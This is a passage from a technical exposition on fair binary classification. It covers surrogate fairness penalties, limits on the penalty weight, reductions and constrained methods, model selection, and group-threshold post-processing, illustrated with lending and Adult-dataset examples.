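- Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proved that in a broader setting the best rule is still a threshold per group, possibly with a random choice at the threshold itself. The random choice matters when many people share the same η. A threshold must accept all of them or none, while a lottery can accept a third.
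- Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, extended the rule to several groups, such as every combination of race and sex. Each group has its own λ, which can be negative, and the correction is a weighted sum of a person's group-membership probabilities.

### What log loss plus a linear penalty learns

Statisticians call a surrogate Fisher consistent if minimizing it gives the same decisions as minimizing the original target. The definition assumes unlimited data and a model that can assign any score to any x.

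Ordinary log loss passes this test. For people with probability η of being qualified, the average log loss at score s is η log(1 + e^(−s)) + (1 − η) log(1 + e^s). Its derivative is σ(s) − η, so the loss is smallest where σ(s) = η, and that score is positive exactly when η > ½.

Now add the linear signed penalty, λ times the average of (A − m)s over qualified people. For people with features x it contributes λ(η/π)(q − m)s, and the minimum moves to

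σ(s) = η × [1 − (λ/π)(q − m)]

The right-hand side is the expression in the best rule, so the score is positive exactly when that rule accepts. Log loss with this penalty is therefore Fisher consistent for equality of opportunity. Song and colleagues worked out the logistic case for demographic parity, and the steps are the same.

They also proved a general theorem that reduces the question to three conditions on the slopes of the losses at a score of zero. The pair above meets all three. One condition fixes the slope of the fairness term relative to the log loss. Rescaling a linear term breaks this condition but does little harm, since the result is still the best rule for a different λ. Centring the term on the wrong share does more harm. If a developer uses A − ½ in place of A − m when m is 0.85, adding a constant to every score changes the penalty, so it no longer compares the groups'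 means. In Song and colleagues' simulations, moving this centre in either direction raised the excess risk, which is the gap between a trained classifier's objective and the lowest achievable value.

The fitted σ(s) no longer estimates the probability that Y = 1. With A visible and the Adult numbers, a woman with a 60% chance of being a high earner gets an output of 0.70, and a man with the same chance gets 0.58. A lender that also needs probabilities to set interest rates would need a separate model for that. The output still works for other error costs. A lender that would ordinarily require η above 0.8 can compare σ(s) with 0.8 instead of ½ to get the best rule for its costs.

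Training stops near the minimum without reaching it. Song and colleagues proved for their logistic case that if the surrogate objective is within δ of its minimum, the original objective is within √(δ/2) of its own. The algebra is the same for equality of opportunity. If the surrogate is within 0.02 of its minimum, the original objective is only guaranteed to be within 0.1 of its own, and tightening that guarantee to 0.01 requires getting the surrogate within 0.0002.

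These results apply less to ordinary logistic regression than they seem to, because its score is a weighted sum of the features and the best rule generally can't be written that way. In the simulations, Song and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model η and the group probability, which real lenders don't have, as inputs, so that a weighted sum could match the best rule exactly.

### How large λ can be

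The equation for σ(s) has a solution only if its right-hand side lies between 0 and 1. In the Adult example, the right-hand side for a woman is 1.17η, which exceeds 1 when η is above about 0.855.

For women with η = 0.9, once the score is high, each extra unit adds about 0.1 to their average log loss, because one in ten of them is not a high earner. It also lowers the penalty by 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.153. Each extra unit therefore lowers the total by about 0.05, so the objective has no minimum.

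The largest admissible λ is the value above which this happens to somebody. For log loss and equality of opportunity, it is π times the smallest of these quantities:

- 1/(q − m), over people with q > m
- (1 − η)/(η(m − q)), over people with q < m

When A is an input to the model, the upper limit on λ is 1.67 for the men in Adult. For the women, it is 0.05 if the highest η among them is 0.855, but only 0.015 if that value is 0.95 and 0.003 if it is 0.99. If η can come arbitrarily close to 1 in the disadvantaged group, no positive λ is admissible. Better features lower the limit because they let the model identify more people who are almost certain to be qualified.

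Song and colleagues tested the limit in the demographic parity simulation, where it is 1.18. They drew 20,000 people with two features, fitted the model with λ = 0.6 as the reference setting, and repeated the experiment 20 times for each value of λ. Excess risk was lowest at 0.6, stayed small up to 1.18, and then rose steeply. The solver still returned a model beyond the limit because the objective included a weak ridge penalty, so a developer would see no error message. In their credit data, the opportunity gap similarly widened again at high λ.

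For equality of opportunity, Song and colleagues' appendix covers two replacements for log loss. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, has a limit of the same form. With equal error costs, this limit is half the log loss's, because the hinge loss has a slope of ½ for a misclassified person however extreme the score, while the slope of the log loss rises from ½ towards 1. The exponential loss has no limit, since it grows faster than any linear term can fall. They simulated it with A visible, unbounded features and λ = 0.3, and excess risk was again lowest at the reference setting. But the exponential loss is sensitive to outliers. A qualified person with a score of −6 adds about 6 to the log loss and about 400 to the exponential loss.

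The limit may be stricter than a linear model needs. A logistic regression can't raise the scores of one group of highly qualified women without changing the scores of everyone who shares their features, and the log loss on those other people may stop the slide. The limit for logistic regression is therefore at least as high, but it depends on the dataset and no simple formula gives it.

A squared penalty can't run away at all. The log loss and the square are both at least zero, so their sum is too. Setting the derivative to zero also shows what the squared penalty learns. If D is the difference in mean scores that remains after training, group 1's mean minus group 0's, the scores satisfy the same equation as before with λ replaced by

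λ′ = 2λD / (m(1 − m))

In the Adult example, a squared penalty with λ = 0.01 that leaves a difference of 0.32 leads to the same decisions as the signed penalty with λ = 0.05. An unrestricted model trained with the squared penalty therefore reaches the best rule for some weight on the gap, but the developer doesn't learn which weight until training ends. That weight can never exceed the value at which the two mean scores are equal, and the real gap may still be open at that value.

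### A penalty of zero with a gap of 50 points

Equal mean scores don't guarantee equal true positive rates (TPRs), and neither do equal mean predicted probabilities. Suppose each group has four qualified people, and the classifier accepts anyone with a positive score.

| | Scores of qualified people | Mean score | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 3, 3, −1, −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Group 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100% |

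The signed, absolute and squared penalties on mean scores are all zero, but the opportunity gap is 50 points. Changing the intercept b adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the penalties at zero but can change the gap. If b rises by 1.5, the classifier accepts all eight people and the gap closes. If b falls by 1.5, it accepts two people from group 0 and nobody from group 1, so the gap reverses to 50 points in favor of group 0.

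Conversely, if the qualified people in one group all score 3 and those in the other all score 1, both groups have a TPR of 100%, but training still lowers accuracy to bring the mean scores together.

Penalizing only the people the classifier rejects doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each group has four qualified people. In group 0, one has a score of −4 and the classifier accepts the other three. In group 1, all four have scores of −1. The total shortfall is 4 in each group, but the TPRs are 75% and 0%.

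None of this contradicts Fisher consistency, which concerns the decisions at the minimum of the whole objective for a given λ. Fisher consistency doesn't make the penalty a measure of the gap, so a developer who trains until the penalty is zero, or requires it to stay below 0.05, has no guarantee about the TPRs.

### Relaxations that fail on data

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) examined the surrogates then in common use, mostly for demographic parity. Moving to equality of opportunity only requires restricting the averages to people with Y = 1, as *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) also notes.

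One study mapped the true gap and each surrogate on a small two-dimensional dataset, for every slope and intercept of a linear classifier. A good surrogate would be near zero wherever the true gap is, but none of them was. The difference in mean scores didn't change with the intercept. The penalty on rejected people followed the true gap more closely but was still far off, except for classifiers that put everyone in the same class.

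Lohaus and colleagues then trained a flexible classifier, based on similarities between people, on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, varying the regularization strength and the limit on the difference in mean scores. Tightening this limit affected the true gap only when regularization was strong. They explain that a flexible model can satisfy the limit by drastically changing a few people's scores. If a group has 1,000 members, raising one person's score by 500 raises the group's mean by 0.5 and alters at most one decision. They conclude that linear surrogates suit simple classifiers. Logistic regression on a moderate number of features is one, but with thousands of features and little ridge regularization it behaves more like the flexible model.

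Two theoretical guarantees also turned out to be weak. Donini and colleagues proved one of them in 2018, showing that the true gap is at most the surrogate's value plus a correction. The correction depends on how far people's scores lie from their decisions, coded as 1 and −1. It is not convex, so training doesn't control it. A developer can compute it after training, but can then also compute the true gap directly.

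*Fairness-aware Classification* gives the other guarantee, using a convex curve for the upper limit on the gap and a concave curve for the lower limit. On the small dataset, no classifier satisfied both constraints unless the developer allowed a gap of more than 1.13 in each direction. The gap can't exceed 1, so wherever the guarantee applied, it didn't rule out any possible gap.

### Repairs

Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, keeps a convex surrogate but tests fairness with the true gap. It minimizes the log loss or another convex loss, plus λ times a signed fairness term, plus a ridge penalty, and searches for the λ at which the true gap is zero. They proved that the true gap changes continuously with λ. The main conditions are a ridge-type penalty, bounded features, and no cluster of people lying exactly on the decision boundary. If the classifier favours group 1 at λ = 0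 and group 0 at some larger λ, some value in between gives no gap, and repeatedly halving the interval will find it. The guarantee holds up to sampling error, because the search uses the gap in the training data.

The search needs the signed term, which keeps pushing as λ grows even after the two mean scores have met.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, attribute poor accuracy and unstable training to the difference between surrogate and true fairness. Their method drops the surrogate for the fairness term and turns the constrained problem into a series of cost-sensitive ones, which weight mistakes differently. They prove that the results converge to the Pareto frontier. The paper covers problems with more than two classes and classifiers that don't use A at decision time.

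In the two-class case, the idea amounts to weighting people in the log loss. For a fixed λ, the best rule follows from these weights:

- 1 for everyone with Y = 0
- 1 − 2(λ/π)(1 − m) for qualified members of group 1
- 1 + 2(λ/π)m for qualified members of group 0

With the Adult numbers and λ = 0.05, each high-earning man has weight 0.94 in the loss and each high-earning woman has weight 1.34. If the model can use A, the classifier that minimizes the weighted log loss accepts a man when 0.94η > 1 − η and a woman when 1.34η > 1 − η. The thresholds on η are therefore 0.515 for men and 0.427 for women, the same as before.

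The developer then measures the true gap, adjusts λ and trains again. While the weights are positive, each round is an ordinary weighted logistic regression, so its loss is convex and can't fall below zero. In this example the weights are positive up to λ = 0.83, no matter how qualified the most qualified women are. Beyond that, the weight on high-earning men turns negative, a complication that also arises with FairGrad's group weights.

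## Choosing the fairness weight or a tolerance

In the Adult example, λ = 0.05 lowered the women's threshold on η from 0.5 to 0.427. If the base rate were 50% instead of 25%, the same λ would lower it only to 0.461, because the rule depends on λ/π. A developer therefore can't reuse a good λ from one dataset on another.

The effect of a given λ also depends on the surrogate. Suppose every qualified person has a score of 1.2 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1. The squared difference in mean scores is 0.64. The predicted probabilities are 0.77 and 0.60, so their squared difference is only 0.029. With the same λ, the penalty on scores is 22 times as large as the penalty on probabilities.

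Feature scaling can change the gap at a given λ because of the ridge penalty. If a lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the weight on income must be 1,000 times larger to give the same scores. The log loss and the fairness loss don't change, but the ridge penalty on that weight becomes a million times larger. Training then shrinks the weight, which changes the gap. Standardizing the features removes this problem within a dataset.

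### Training over a grid

The usual solution is to train a model for each of many values of λ and compare the results. Bechavod and Ligett do this in five steps:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a test set.
2. For each λ, starting at zero, choose the ridge weight ρ by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting on part of the training set and scoring on the rest.
3. Train a model for each λ and its ρ, using the surrogate.
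4. Select the model with the lowest sum of error rate and true gap on the training set.
5. Measure the selected model's accuracy and gap on the test set.

They repeat this with five random splits and average the results. Step 4 uses the true gap rather than the surrogate, although in their COMPAS results the two fell together as λ grew.

Most developers would do step 4 on a separate validation set. Suppose a lender gets these invented results there:

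| λ | Accuracy | Opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 12.0 |
| 0.01 | 84.8% | 8.0 |
| 0.03 | 84.3% | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.1% | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 78.5% | 3.0 |

The model with λ = 1 is worse on both measures than the one with λ = 0.3, so the lender can discard it. The other five form the Pareto frontier of this grid, and the best one depends on the selection rule. Error plus gap is lowest at λ = 0.1, where it is 16.9 + 2.0 = 18.9. This rule treats a point of gap as equal to a point of error, which is about 78 times the exchange rate behind the Adult thresholds above. A lender that wants the most accurate model with a gap of at most 5 points would choose λ = 0.03.

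*Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) uses another rule, which shortlists every setting with more than 90% of the best accuracy and then takes the one with the smallest gap. Here the cutoff is 76.5%, so all six models qualify and the rule picks λ = 0.3.

A 90% cutoff can be too loose. About three quarters of the people in Adult are not high earners, so a classifier that rejects everyone is about 75% accurate and has no opportunity gap. The ordinary linear model in Donini and colleagues' tests was 81% accurate when it could use A. Ninety percent of that is 73%, so the classifier that rejects everyone would pass.

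Donini and colleagues also applied their selection rule to a classifier with no fairness term, to test whether the rule was enough by itself. It helped a little, reducing the linear model's gap from 14 to 13 points on Adult and from 17 to 11 on a German credit dataset when A was among the inputs.

### Fixing a tolerance and finding the weight

People outside the technical team can discuss whether two true positive rates should be within 2 points of each other, but few of them could say whether λ should be 0.03. Constrained training therefore takes the tolerance ε as its input:

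minimize the error rate, subject to |TPR₀ − TPR₁| ≤ ε

Suppose group 0 is ahead, and let G = TPR₀ − TPR₁. The Lagrangian combines the goal and the limit in one expression:

L(θ, λ) = error(θ) + λ(G − ε), with λ ≥ 0

The solution is a balance point, where θ makes L as small as possible and λ makes it as large as possible. When G is above ε, the bracket is positive and a larger λ increases L. When G is below ε, a smaller λ does. An algorithm can therefore update λ after each round of training:

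λ ← max(0, λ + step × (G − ε))

In an invented run with ε = 0.02 and a step size of 1, ordinary training leaves a gap of 0.12, so λ rises from 0 to 0.10. Retraining with that weight cuts the gap to 0.05, and λ rises to 0.13. The next model has a gap of 0.01, within the tolerance, so λ falls to 0.12. With small enough steps, λ settles where the gap equals ε, or at zero if the ordinary model already meets the tolerance. A second term with its own multiplier covers the case where group 1 is ahead.

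The final λ also measures the tradeoff between fairness and accuracy. If it is 0.12, loosening the tolerance by one percentage point would lower the error rate by about 0.12 points.

### The reductions method

Since the gap has no useful gradient, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, replace the constrained problem with a series of ordinary weighted classifications. They work through demographic parity and equalized odds, and note that equality of opportunity has the same form. Their constraints compare each group's TPR with the TPR of all qualified people, in both directions, so two groups need four multipliers. For equality of opportunity, the algorithm runs as follows:

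1. Give all four multipliers the same value. Their effects cancel, so the first classifier is an ordinary one.
2. Measure each group's TPR and its distance from the overall TPR.
3. Increase the multipliers of the constraints that the classifier violates relative to the others, keeping the total below a cap B.
4. Convert the multipliers into weights on the training examples and fit a new classifier.
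5. Repeat from step 2, averaging over all the classifiers and multipliers so far. Stop when no other classifier or set of multipliers could improve its side of L by more than a preset amount.

The lending table shows how step 4 works. Of the 200 applicants, 60 are qualified members of group 0 and 40 are qualified members of group 1, which is 0.3 and 0.2 of the total. Suppose group 1 has fallen behind, and the net multipliers are 0.05 for group 0 and −0.05 for group 1. The weights are then:

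- 1 − 0.05/0.3 = 0.83 for each qualified member of group 0
- 1 + 0.05/0.2 = 1.25 for each qualified member of group 1
- 1 for everyone else

The qualified people's total weight is still 100, but group 1 now accounts for half of it instead of 40%. The lender can fit the next model with any logistic regression program that accepts weights.

When larger multipliers make a person's weight negative, Agarwal and colleagues switch the person's label and make the weight positive. If the multipliers were 0.36 and −0.36, a qualified member of group 0 would have a weight of −0.2, so the algorithm would treat them as unqualified with a weight of 0.2.

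The output is a randomised mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. For each applicant, the lender draws one classifier from the mixture and follows its decision. The mixture can meet a tolerance that none of its classifiers meets alone. For example, if one classifier has a gap of 4 points in favour of group 0 and another has one of 2 points in favour of group 1, using the first for a third of applicants and the second for the rest gives an average gap of zero.

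Exponentiated gradient reduction can give two identical applicants different decisions. The Alan Turing Institute's guide to the technique, *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction*, lists this as a limitation, along with slow convergence and sensitivity to the tolerance and the learning rate.

If a lottery is unacceptable, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a grid search. With two groups, the search for equality of opportunity covers one number, because the adjustment to group 0's weights determines the adjustment to group 1's. The developer fits one weighted classifier for each value and keeps the best. In their tests, which used demographic parity and equalized odds, the grid sometimes did not reach the smallest gaps on the training data but closely matched the mixture on the test data. With four groups the grid would need three dimensions, which they think would take too much computation.

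Agarwal and colleagues proved that the mixture has nearly the lowest error possible under the constraints. The proof assumes each round finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, but logistic regression minimizes weighted log loss. The proof also allows each group's TPR to miss its limit, even on the training data, by about 10 points when the cap B is 10 and by about 1 point when it is 100. A higher cap can require many more rounds.

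### Constraining the mean scores

Donini and colleagues put the tolerance on the difference in mean scores among qualified people, |θ·d| ≤ ε. The constraint is convex, and with ε = 0 a developer can meet it by rewriting the data. The rewrite drops the feature i with the largest difference and changes every other feature j:

new xⱼ = xⱼ − xᵢ × dⱼ/dᵢ

In the earlier two-feature example, d was 1.0 for income and −0.5 for years at the address. The developer drops income and replaces years with years + 0.5 × income. Among qualified people, the groups' averages on the new feature differ by −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0. Any linear model trained on the rewritten data therefore gives qualified people in both groups the same mean score, and the developer has no λ to tune. Donini and colleagues showed that this also works with the lasso, a method that sets many weights to exactly zero.

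The ε in this method is in units of the score and isn't a tolerance on the TPRs, so the developer still has to measure the actual TPR gap afterwards.

### Tracing the whole frontier in one run

With either λ or ε, a developer has to state a preference before seeing its effect on accuracy. Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, produce the whole set of trade-offs so that the developer can choose afterwards. They treat the log loss and the fairness loss as two separate objectives. Their fairness loss is mainly for demographic parity, but they also give a version for equality of opportunity.

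Their algorithm starts with five random models. In each round, it copies every model on its list and improves the copies with several small steps, each on a random batch of data. The direction of each step is a weighted average of the two objectives' gradients, recalculated every time. Copies of the same model end up different because their batches differ. The algorithm then deletes every model that another model beats on both objectives and continues with the rest. In the experiments, it stopped at 1,500 models or after 1,000 steps along any path.

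Liu and Vicente compared this with solving a constrained problem for each tolerance in an evenly spaced grid. They found that 70% to 80% of the resulting models were dominated, meaning that another model from the grid was at least as good on both objectives and better on one. A grid can therefore give far fewer useful models than it has tolerances.

Liu and Vicente's algorithm traces a frontier between surrogates for accuracy and the fairness gap, so a developer still needs to compute each model's actual accuracy and gap on validation data. The algorithm also has its own settings, such as step and batch sizes, which Liu and Vicente chose by grid search.

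### What the toolkits include

Fairlearn's *Reductions* guide documents the reductions method as ExponentiatedGradient. A user passes ExponentiatedGradient a model, such as scikit-learn's logistic regression, and a constraint, which is TruePositiveRateParity for equality of opportunity. The model must accept sample weights. Fairlearn's developers warn that predictions can be random, which scikit-learn users may not expect.

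The constraint's difference_bound setting limits the distance between each group's TPR and the overall TPR, so the gap between two groups can be up to twice the bound. The largest allowed gap depends on each group's share of the qualified people. If the shares are equal, a bound of 1 point allows a gap of 2 points. In Adult, 85% of high earners are men, so the women's TPR is further from the overall TPR than the men's is, at 0.85 times the gap. The same bound then allows a gap of 1/0.85, or about 1.2 points.

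AIF360 (2021) added the reductions method, as a wrapper around Fairlearn's code, and its grid search in version 0.4.0. AIF360 also includes PrejudiceRemover, which adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the information predictions carry about A, whatever the label. That makes it closer to demographic parity than to equality of opportunity. Neither toolkit includes Liu and Vicente's method or the data rewrite, although Donini and colleagues have published their own code.

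### Controlling the trade-off in newer models

Work from 2026 applies the same two controls to models other than logistic regression. Boosting builds a classifier from many small models, usually decision trees, each concentrating on the errors of the earlier ones. In *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) adjust the training weights before fitting each tree. For equality of opportunity, they change the weights only as much as needed to make the total weights on the two groups' qualified people differ by at most ε. They say this doesn't guarantee a fair classifier, so their ε isn't a tolerance on the opportunity gap either.

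Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026) use a weight instead in *OT-FairBoost*. They add a distance between the two groups' distributions of predictions, multiplied by a user-set weight λ, to the loss of gradient-boosted trees. They note that FairGBM, an earlier method meant to constrain the groups' error rates, constrains smooth substitutes for those rates.

λ is harder to adjust in tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables. A bank gives the model some labelled rows and gets predictions for new rows without any training, so it has no training loss to add a fairness term to. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, therefore put λ in the pretraining loss. Their network has a second output that predicts A, and λ multiplies its loss. Training reverses that output's gradient before it reaches the shared layers,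 which removes information about A from them.

Kenfack and colleagues pretrained separate versions of their model with λ = 0.1, 0.7, 10 and 25, so a bank that wants a different trade-off switches to another version. Each version applies one λ to every table, though the same λ can have very different effects on different data. The fairness term also targets information about A in general rather than the opportunity gap, so the bank has to measure that gap on its own data.

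### Where selection goes wrong

Choosing λ by looking at the test set makes a method look better than it is. Bechavod and Ligett compared their method with three others on COMPAS, using results published by Zafar and colleagues. They note that those results came from settings tuned after seeing the trade-off curve on the test set, while their own selection used only the training set. To see the size of the effect, suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 5 points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will be about 1.3 points on average. Models measured on the same test set have related errors, so the real effect is smaller but in the same direction.

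Selecting on the training set also tends to underestimate the gap on new people, because training has already reduced the gap for the people in that set. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the excess over the tolerance shrinks with the number of qualified people in each group, typically in proportion to one over its square root, so a group with a quarter as many qualified people has about twice the excess. Donini and colleagues observed larger gaps when they trained their models on fewer people.

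Even a fresh validation set may be too small to check a tight tolerance. In the lending table both TPRs are 75%, measured on 60 and 40 qualified people. The standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so the measured gap of zero is consistent with a true gap of up to 17 points in either direction. To bring the standard error down to 1 point, the lender would need about 3,750 qualified people in each group. A dataset the size of German Credit, which has 1,000 people, is too small to verify a tolerance of 1 point.

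Finally, a grid over λ can miss good models altogether. Suppose only three classifiers are available:

| Classifier | Error rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 15% | 12 |
| Q | 17% | 7 |
| R | 18% | 0 |

P, Q and R are all on the Pareto frontier, because none of them beats another on both error and gap. But minimizing error + λ × gap never selects Q, which has a lower sum than P only if λ is above 0.4 and a lower sum than R only if λ is below 0.14. A lender that tolerates a gap of up to 7 points and doesn't randomize between classifiers should still choose Q.

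This happens because Q lies above the straight line between P and R on a plot of error against gap, and minimizing a weighted sum of the two can reach only points on the lower edge of the plot's convex hull. A lottery that uses P for 7 in 12 applicants and R for the rest does better than Q, with a gap of 7 points and an error rate of 16.25%, provided that P's gap and R's zero gap are measured between the same two groups. The reductions method finds mixtures of this kind.

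With a convex fairness loss, penalized logistic regression has a convex frontier between log loss and fairness loss, and varying λ traces it. The frontier between the error rate and the actual gap in true positive rates may still not be convex, so a developer who sees the gap jump between neighbouring values of λ should try a constrained method before concluding that no model has a gap in between.

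## Adjusting thresholds after training instead of changing the loss

A lender can also fit an ordinary logistic regression, without changing the training loss, and then pick a separate threshold for each group so that the true positive rates match. This is called post-processing because it changes the decisions but not the model. When the classifier can use the group attribute A, the rule that minimizes error plus the gap in true positive rates also has one threshold per group, so post-processing and a fairness loss have the same ideal classifier. They differ in how close they get to it with a real model and in whether they require the applicant's group.

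### Matching points on two ROC curves

As a threshold falls, the lender accepts more people who would repay and more who would default. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. Hardt and colleagues draw one curve per group and choose a point on each so that the TPRs are equal.

Suppose the lender scores 100 applicants in each group. As before, 60 applicants in group 0 and 40 in group 1 would repay. The predicted probabilities are accurate, and within each group, the applicants added in a given row of this invented table all have the same probability of repaying. An error is a rejected repayer or an accepted defaulter.

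| TPR | Defaulters accepted, group 0 | Defaulters accepted, group 1 | Errors, group 0 | Errors, group 1 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 3 | 26 | 19 | 45 |
| 70% | 4 | 6 | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| 80% | 7 | 12 | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| 90% | 16 | 27 | 22 | 31 | 53 |

With no fairness requirement, the lender uses a threshold of one half for everyone. This minimizes errors in each group, for a total of 37, and gives TPRs of 80% in group 0 and 70% in group 1. To close the 10-point gap, the lender chooses the row with the fewest total errors, which is a TPR of 80% for both groups. Group 0 keeps its threshold, and group 1's drops to just under 0.4. The lender then accepts ten more people from group 1, of whom four would repay and six would not, so it makes two more errors among the 200 applicants.

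A real curve has many more points, but the lender doesn't need to check them all. If both curves are concave, the total cost is a convex function of the shared TPR, so Hardt and colleagues use ternary search to find the minimum. The search computes the cost one third and two thirds of the way along the range, discards the outer third next to the point with the higher cost, and repeats on the remaining range.

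If the groups' ROC curves are smooth, a lender can satisfy equality of opportunity without randomizing, because the groups only have to match on TPR. Equalized odds also requires them to match on FPR, and the two curves may not cross at a useful point, so the lender may have to choose between thresholds at random.

The method can also allow a gap between the groups' TPRs. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, choose each group's TPR and FPR from the region its ROC curve makes achievable. For equality of opportunity this is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. In the example, allowing a gap of 5 points means accepting half of the ten extra applicants, for a total of 38 errors.

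To set the thresholds, the lender needs a sample of people with scores, labels and groups, but not the features or the model's weights, so it can adjust a model that it bought from a vendor. If the vendor supplies only yes-or-no decisions, the adjustment loses more accuracy. The most accurate way to equalize the TPRs is then to reject one in eight of group 0's accepted applicants at random, which brings both groups to 70% with about 42 errors.

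### How close thresholds come to the best fair classifier

Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is the true probability of Y = 1 given x and A, the right thresholds produce the most accurate classifier that satisfies equality of opportunity, so no change to the training loss could do better.

The proof constructs a new classifier that imitates an arbitrary fair one. For each applicant, the new classifier draws a random person with the same score and group and copies the fair classifier's decision for that person. Because the true probability captures everything that x and A reveal about repayment, the copied decisions have the same TPRs, FPRs and error rate as the originals. Any fair classifier therefore has an equally good counterpart that uses only the score and A.

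A second theorem covers real scores, which only approximate the true probabilities. Let d be the largest difference, across all groups, labels and thresholds, between the share of people whose score exceeds the threshold and the share whose true probability does. The adjusted classifier's error rate is then at most 2√2 × d, or about 2.8d, above that of the best fair classifier. If d is 1 percentage point, the excess is at most 2.8 points, but if d is 10 points, the bound is 28 points, which is too loose to help a lender.

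### A counterexample that discards the score

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case in which post-processing fails badly. Bechavod and Ligett used a version of it to argue for their penalty. It is the earlier example, in which A matches the label 90% of the time, a second feature matches it 80% of the time, and the two are independent given the label. Half the people have Y = 1.

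The most accurate classifier accepts everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0. It errs 10% of the time, and its opportunity gap is 100 percentage points. A developer who keeps only these decisions knows only each person's group, A, and can equalize the true positive rates only by accepting the same random share of each group, which is wrong half the time. Training with a strong enough penalty finds a rule that uses only the second feature, errs 20% of the time and leaves no gap.

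Adjusting the score, however, finds it too. There are only four kinds of people:

| A | Second feature | Probability that Y = 1 | Threshold of 0.5 for all | Thresholds of 0.8 (group 1) and 0.2 (group 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 | accept | accept |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | accept | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 | reject | accept |
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | reject | reject |

The rule in the last column accepts exactly the people whose second feature is 1. Its TPR is 80% in both groups, and its error rate is 20%, the lowest possible for any rule with equal TPRs. Ordinary logistic regression can produce these probabilities exactly, with the score 4.39 × A + 2.77 × (second feature) − 3.58. The 50% error rate therefore comes from discarding the score before the adjustment.

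Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge that post-processing works after training with a strictly convex loss, such as the log loss, if the model can represent any function. It fails after training with the hinge loss, which in this example is minimized by giving everyone in a group the same score. Part of the confusion is about terms. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) points out that researchers use "post-processing" both for adjusting yes-or-no decisions and for setting thresholds on a score.

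Woodworth and colleagues' second example is harder to dismiss. The model can use only one feature and is trained with squared loss, which is strictly convex. Training selects A, the better predictor, so everyone in a group has the same score and no threshold can separate them. Logistic regression with a strong enough lasso penalty would give the same result. A ridge penalty shrinks the weight on the second feature but doesn't set it to zero, so thresholds still recover the 20% rule.

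### Comparing methods on equal terms

Early comparisons on real data slightly favoured the penalty. On COMPAS, where equality of opportunity means equal false positive rates, Bechavod and Ligett's squared penalty reached 66.4% accuracy and post-processing reached 65.9%, both with a 2-point gap in those rates. But Bechavod and Ligett took the post-processing result from Zafar and colleagues, whose ordinary logistic regression was 66.8% accurate, while Bechavod and Ligett's was 67.2% accurate. The different starting models could explain most of the half-point difference.

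Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that comparisons like this have two common flaws. First, the methods start from models of different quality. Second, most training methods leave some gap while post-processing usually removes it completely, and leaving a gap can by itself make a method look more accurate.

Unprocessing makes it possible to compare models with different gaps. It takes a model trained for fairness and chooses the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, with no limit on the gap. The resulting accuracy measures how good the model's underlying scores are. Suppose one model is 79% accurate with a gap of 5 points and another is 81% accurate with a gap of 15, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the first model's accuracy only to 80%, the second has better scores, and adjusting its thresholds to reach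 a gap of 5 points should leave it more accurate than the first.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets. Five came from a US census survey and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows, and the sixth was a medical survey with about 49,000. They compared 20 methods: four standard models, including logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, and 16 pairings of those models with fairness techniques, such as the reductions method. They tried 50 random settings of each method on each dataset. The constraint was equalized odds, and they measured its violation as the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap between any two racial groups.

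For each dataset, they chose the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data, ignoring fairness, and set group thresholds for each tolerance in steps of one point. On the test data, this model matched or beat all the others at every level of violation, within the 95% confidence intervals. On the census datasets, it was always based on boosted trees. In three of the five cases, its training had included a fairness technique, so these techniques sometimes produce good scores even if their own decisions aren't the best available. Training with the main reductions method took about ten times as long as training the boosted trees alone, while solving for the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

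In the detailed results for two of the datasets, no model based on logistic regression came close to the best trade-offs. This suggests that a lender allowed to use A could gain more from switching to a better model and adjusting its thresholds than from adding a fairness loss to a logistic regression.

The study has several gaps, however:

- The thresholds use each person's race at decision time, so the result doesn't apply to attribute-blind classifiers.
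- All the data is tabular. Cruz and Hardt leave images and text to future work.
- The 20 methods don't include the penalties on mean scores or predicted probabilities described earlier.
- The constraint is equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues' theorems also cover equality of opportunity, but Cruz and Hardt did not test it separately.
- Results on the medical survey, the smallest dataset, varied the most. Cruz and Hardt suggest that scores learned from less data may be further from the true probabilities.

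### Fairlearn's threshold tool on eight evaluations

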